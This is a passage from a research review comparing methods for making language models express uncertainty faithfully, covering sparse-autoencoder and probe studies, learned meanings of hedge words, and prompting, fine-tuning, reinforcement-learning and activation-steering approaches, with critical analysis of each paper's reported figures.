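The activations of Gemma 4 31B followed the same pattern. A probe applied just after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. If hedging depends on the same internal state, this would help explain why MUC produces so many abstentions, and why making a model sound less committed doesn't automatically make its doubt more accurate.

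Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the separation at a finer scale. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that, like transcoders, work with a large set of features. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for four multiple-choice options. They compared confident with uncertain answers among those that were right, and right with wrong answers among those that were confident. From these comparisons, they sorted features in Llama-3.1-8B into 700 linked only to uncertainty, 255 linked only to errors and 102 linked to both.

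Most of the error features that Patel and colleagues tested made no difference to accuracy when switched off. Switching off a single uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, so some uncertainty features do more than reflect the model's uncertainty. Switching off 55 of the features linked to both error and uncertainty raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21.

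This probably made calibration worse, although the paper presents it as an improvement in quality. A model has an entropy of about 0.21 when it puts 95% of the probability on one option and the rest on another. The altered model was about that sure of its answers on average, but only 63% of them were right.

The three groups are less distinct than they look from the counts. The researchers had compared the most and least confident quarters of answers. When they instead split all answers at the median confidence, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that group, and most of the rest were linked to uncertainty too. Uncertainty and correctness therefore seem partly separate in the model, which fits the results of Miao and Ungar's probes. However, neither study measured how much doubt the answers expressed in words.

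### Do hedge words have stable meanings?

Readers also need to take a calibrated hedge to mean what the model's record supports. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people and models use such phrases. They used earlier psychological studies to compile the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The value for "toss-up", for example, is 0.50. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use expressions from the list and converted the models' wording into numbers.

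When the wording was interpreted as people would interpret it, it predicted correct answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where more confident wording went with more errors. Duan and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how models and people use the same words. For example, models often use "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do.

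Their remedy, VOCAL, learns a separate value for each expression from the model's record of right and wrong answers. For an expression that appears alone in an answer, the best-fitting value is the share of those answers that are right. If a model writes "possible" in 100 such answers and 80 are right, "possible" gets a value near 0.80. If an answer contains several expressions, VOCAL averages their values. It also pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other, because a phrase such as "faint chance" may appear too rarely to give a reliable value by itself. Duan and colleagues report that the learned values identify errors about as well as methods that sample many answers, but require only one answer.

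VOCAL changes the interpretation of hedges but not their wording. A program can look up "possible" and act on its learned value of 0.80, but a person who reads the word in its ordinary sense will still be misled. The learned values also depend on the questions they were learned from, which came from maths, science and medicine.

Liu and Cohan's results give reason to doubt that such values would transfer to other subjects, although the results concern internal confidence and VOCAL's values concern correctness. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in most of MUC's experiments, the typical error was 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.29 on questions from a different set, the largest such error among the 13 models. The rank correlation of its expressions between sets was 0.46, and only 0.18 without unhedged sentences.

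In most of the models, the same phrase also went with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average correlation between the two was 0.69, so its "probably" may express more confidence on easy trivia than on questions about obscure people. Within a single question set, the internal confidence behind different expressions tended to fall in a narrow range, so a change from "likely" to "possibly" may carry little information.

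Steering could change these meanings again. Neither study tested steered models, and an answer that says "maybe" because of a large α may not be right as often as one that says it without steering. Fitting VOCAL's values separately to answers with and without MUC would show whether steering makes each phrase a more or less reliable sign that an answer is right. Comparing the steered values with the human ones would then test whether answers with "maybe" are right about as often as readers expect.

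## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

The simplest alternative to steering is to instruct the model in the prompt to hedge when it is unsure. The instruction adds a few tokens to each question and works on any model that follows instructions, without access to the model's activations.

Ji and colleagues already use such a sentence to draw out hedged answers when they measure verbal uncertainty. But the main results in their preprint compare MUC only with the unsteered model, random vectors and variants of MUC, so they don't show what prompting with that sentence would achieve by itself. If the prompt hedged most of the wrong answers that MUC hedges, an operator would have little reason to sample ten answers per question. If it hedged right answers as often as wrong ones, MUC might be worth the extra sampling because it hedges selectively.

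It is unclear whether the verbal uncertainty scores before steering come from the hedging prompt. If they do, incorrect responses averaged 0.40 with that prompt alone, possibly with refusals included. Steering raised the average by only 0.13.

### Better prompts

MetaFaith (Liu and colleagues) tested four short hedging instructions on 16 models, and no wording worked best across models. MUC also steers three of these models. On PopQA, the best instruction raised their faithfulness scores (cMFG) from 0.59 to 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.52 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.55 to 0.63 for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, so most of the gap to a perfect score remains after a simple request to hedge.

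These scores can't replace the missing comparison with MUC. cMFG leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, and Liu and colleagues report that the model declined at most 5% of questions in every setting. Ji and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B declined 42.8% of PopQA questions even before steering. Different prompts, sampling settings or definitions of declining could explain the gap. A fair test would have to run both methods on the same model under the same conditions.

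More elaborate prompts helped a little more. Liu and colleagues added 12 strategies to the basic request and tested them with five models on PopQA and two other question sets. Worked examples that included reasoning brought average scores to 0.62–0.65, compared with 0.56–0.60 for the basic request. The paper reports the best of 5 to 10 wordings for each strategy, so an operator's first attempt would probably gain less. But a prompt designed for calibration, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before it states its confidence, cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on PopQA from 0.59 to 0.23.

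The method proposed in MetaFaith, also called MetaFaith, uses a strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write system prompts. These prompts describe the model receiving them as highly aware of how sure it is and give it examples of hedging phrases. The paper also tests prompts with the hedging examples but without the description. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, with a range where prompts from the two writer models led to different scores.

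| | Basic request | Best simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

MetaFaith clearly beat the basic request in all four models, but for Gemini the best simple instruction did about as well. The hedging examples alone produced between half and three quarters of the gain over the basic request, which suggests that the description of self-awareness matters less than Liu and colleagues claim when they call it crucial. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit by listing some hedging phrases in the prompt.

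Accuracy stayed about the same, and human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the basic request in 83% of comparisons. That is encouraging, but the preference doesn't show that the answers lead readers to better decisions. The study doesn't compare MetaFaith with steering either.

### Training on matching hedges

Prompting can only instruct a model to match its hedges to its internal confidence, while fine-tuning can train it on thousands of examples of such hedging. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) build these examples from the model's own answers, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT).

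They sample ten answers to each question. For each answer, they compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, then use a fixed scale to turn that share into a phrase. A share between 0.40 and 0.55 becomes "possible", one between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain". In one version, another model rewrites the answer to include the phrase. In the other, a template adds a sentence such as "It is likely." at the end. They then fine-tune the original model on all ten hedged answers, without needing to know which are right. Because the training data keeps the answers in the proportions in which the model gave them, training should change the hedges without changing how likely the model is to give each answer.

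On PopQA, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.71 to 0.79 on cMFG with the woven-in version, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 with a hedging prompt and no training. After training on PopQA, OLMo 2 13B also outscored the prompt on other datasets, with 0.76 versus 0.60 on Natural Questions and 0.77 versus 0.59 on TriviaQA. The judge's instructions used the same scale of phrases as the training data, which probably favours the trained models somewhat.

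Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The fine-tuned model then hedges in a single pass, without sampling or steering.

Training made the woven-in version of OLMo 2 13B less accurate than the untrained model with a plain prompt, by 1.7 points on PopQA, 3.3 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA. The untrained model did better with the hedging prompt, and compared with that result the losses were 3.0, 6.6 and 3.5 points. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which accepts any response that contains a correct answer and so favours longer responses.

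The wording also has a problem that the scores don't measure. The lowest phrase on the scale is "impossible", and the trained OLMo 2 13B used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers. One sampled answer says it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. Michell was the model's guess, but a reader would take the sentence as a denial. In the earlier example, where one answer in ten named Southend, the training data would include "It is impossible that Southend is the 29th largest city in England." A phrase such as "this is only a guess" would express low confidence better. Eikema and colleagues found that a second set of phrases worked about as well as the first, so changing the scale should be easy.

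Like MUC, FUT can't catch consistent errors, and it even trains the model to call them "certain".

### Training abstention into one layer

*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to behave as if it were being steered. Lei Yu and Nicola Cancedda co-wrote both this paper and MUC, but the goal here is abstention instead of hedging.

CASAL also starts with ten answers per question, but it compares them with accepted answers. A question counts as known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. The steering vector v is the difference in means at one layer, unknown questions minus known ones. Each question then gets a target for that layer's activations h:

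unknown question: target = h + α·v

known question: target = h − α·v

Training adjusts one part of that layer until its output is as close as possible to the targets. The layer then produces the steered activations without any intervention while the model answers.

The next table shows results on questions from a different part of each collection than the training questions.

| | TriviaQA | PopQA |
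|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions answered wrongly | 50.7% → 32.4% | 74.4% → 23.4% |
| Known questions refused | 7.9% → 11.7% | 18.2% → 19.1% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 95.8% → 90.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |

The accuracy and refusal rates on known questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy was presumably measured only on the questions the model attempted. If so, the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from 88% to 80% on TriviaQA and from 75% to 68% on PopQA. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on the mix of known and unknown questions. With three known TriviaQA questions for every unknown one, the model would lose about 26 right answers for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. With equal numbers of each, it would lose about 9 right answers for every 18 wrong ones avoided.

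CASAL trained on TriviaQA also reduced wrong attempts on EntityQA, a separate question set about named entities, reportedly from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this drop is doubtful because the paper reports the same starting rate and starting accuracy, to two decimals, for both datasets, and another of its tables gives a different starting accuracy for EntityQA.

With 640 training examples, the method matched two common fine-tuning methods that used 12,800. It also barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

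Yang and colleagues also compared training with CASAL to steering during the answer with Contrastive Activation Addition, a standard method. Both reduced hallucinations on unknown questions by about the same amount, but steering lost more accuracy on known ones. This favours training, but the result may not apply to MUC, which steers only the answers it flags and varies the steering strength.

CASAL doesn't teach a model to hedge, because it discards questions that the model gets right four, five or six times out of ten, where a hedged answer would be most useful.

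### Rewarding a model for stating its doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In one experiment, the model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward is

2p − p² if the answer is right

−p² if it is wrong

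If a model states confidence p and its chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, but only 0.27 by stating 0.9. The reward is also higher for right answers, so it encourages accuracy as well as honest confidence.

After training, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and the calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A model that always stated 35.8% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence also helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

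In a second experiment, the model learns to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it is uncertain. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the model has a chance q of being right, it earns 7q − 2 points on average without the marker and 3.5q with it, so it scores higher on average with the marker when q is below about 57%. The designers can adjust this threshold by changing the points, much as an operator of MUC can change how readily it steers.

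Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after, so about two in five errors still lacked it. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because more responses included the required final answer line, not because the model recalled more facts. Only 58.9% of responses included that line before training, and nearly all did afterwards. A response without the line can't count as correct, and among responses that had it, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

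The marker and the score are both more useful to software than to a casual reader. A program can respond to the marker or a low score by running a search, which may correct the answer. Only part of the evidence concerns short recall questions. The test sets include Natural Questions, where moderately confident errors remained hardest to remove, but also HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

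### Steering towards the right answer

Some steering methods try to change the answer instead of its wording. One is USteer, the method that Liu and colleagues at Qualcomm use to raise a model's confidence in reasoning tasks. At selected late layers, it finds the token that the activations currently favour most and scores how well they agree with it:

g = (w·z)² / ‖z‖²

where z holds the rescaled activations and w is the model's vector for that token. The score g is high when the activations point along w, and USteer takes one small step to raise it at each of these layers for every token.

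In the main experiment, accuracy rose on all four reasoning tests for both models, by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.4 to 2.2 in Qwen2.5-3B. Some of these gains are tiny, since 0.4 points is one extra correct answer out of 254. The method needs no training, although Liu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each dataset. It slowed the models by only 2% to 6%.

None of the tests used short factual questions, where extra confidence could do harm. USteer doesn't check whether the favoured token is right. In a chain of reasoning, extra confidence may help the model stick to a sound approach. But if the model wrongly favours "Bournemouth" as a short answer, the same push could entrench the error, which is the opposite of what a hedging method is meant to do.

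In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measure how far they must push a model's activations to change its answers to trivia questions. Just before the model answers, they read its last ten layers to find the word it seems most likely to produce. They then push the activations towards or away from that word, raising the push from 1% of the activations' length to at most 50%, until the meaning of the answer changes. Wrong answers changed more easily. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average push needed was 4.7% for wrong answers and 15.1% for right ones.

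The researchers report that steering only the wrong answers corrected up to 10–20% of them on most datasets. On TriviaQA, the figure was 12.3% to 24.6% across three models, but on PopQA it was only 2.8% to 6.3%. In many of the corrected cases, the internal reading had already pointed to the right answer while the model wrote a wrong one. The low figure for PopQA suggests that this is uncommon for obscure facts, where hedging or abstaining may be the best a model can do.

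These recovery rates are upper bounds for this form of steering, because the researchers used the accepted answers to decide which responses to steer. A deployed system would have to guess, and would steer some right answers by mistake. The push is by definition large enough to change the answer, so each of those right answers would become wrong. If a share π of the steered answers are wrong and steering corrects a share r of them, the system gains correct answers only when

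π·r > 1 − π, or π > 1 / (1 + r)

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, r is 0.246, so more than 80% of the steered answers would have to be wrong for steering to correct more answers than it spoils. If only 70 out of 100 were wrong, steering would correct about 17 answers and spoil 30. On PopQA, where r is 0.063 for the same model, the threshold is 94%. A poor detector does less harm with hedging, because "maybe Bournemouth" still gives the reader the right city if the hedge was unnecessary.

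### The methods side by side

The table summarises what each method needs and what researchers have reported for it. The studies used different models, questions and scoring rules, so the figures don't show which method is best.

| Method | Access to weights | Cost per question | Training needed | Effect on correct answers | Evidence on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging prompt | No | A few extra tokens | None | Up 1–3 points in OLMo 2 13B, with lenient scoring | Small gains in faithfulness |
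| MetaFaith | No | A longer prompt | None | Little change | Larger gains in faithfulness on PopQA |
| MUC | Yes | Ten extra answers plus judging, or a quick probe | A steering vector and a detector, plus optional probes | Down 1–2 points on average | Fewer confident errors in four models |
| FUT | For training | One ordinary answer | Fine-tuning on the model's own hedged answers | Down 0–4 points against a plain prompt | Large gains in faithfulness on three collections |
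| CASAL | For training | One ordinary answer | Part of one layer, using accepted answers | Accuracy on known questions down 6–7 points on TriviaQA and PopQA | Fewer wrong attempts on unknown questions |
| Confidence scores | For training | Reasoning, an answer and a score | Reinforcement learning, using accepted answers | Up 1 point | Partial, as some questions need several facts |
| Uncertainty marker | For training | Reasoning with markers | Reinforcement learning, using accepted answers | Up 11 points, probably through complete answer lines | Partial, for the same reason |
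| USteer | Yes | 2–6% more time | None, but the strength needs tuning | Up 0.4–4.8 points on reasoning tests | None |
| Steering until the answer changes | Yes | Up to 100 trial answers | None beyond a ready-made tool for reading layers | Right answers lost whenever the system steers them | 3–25% of wrong answers recovered, if the system knows which are wrong |
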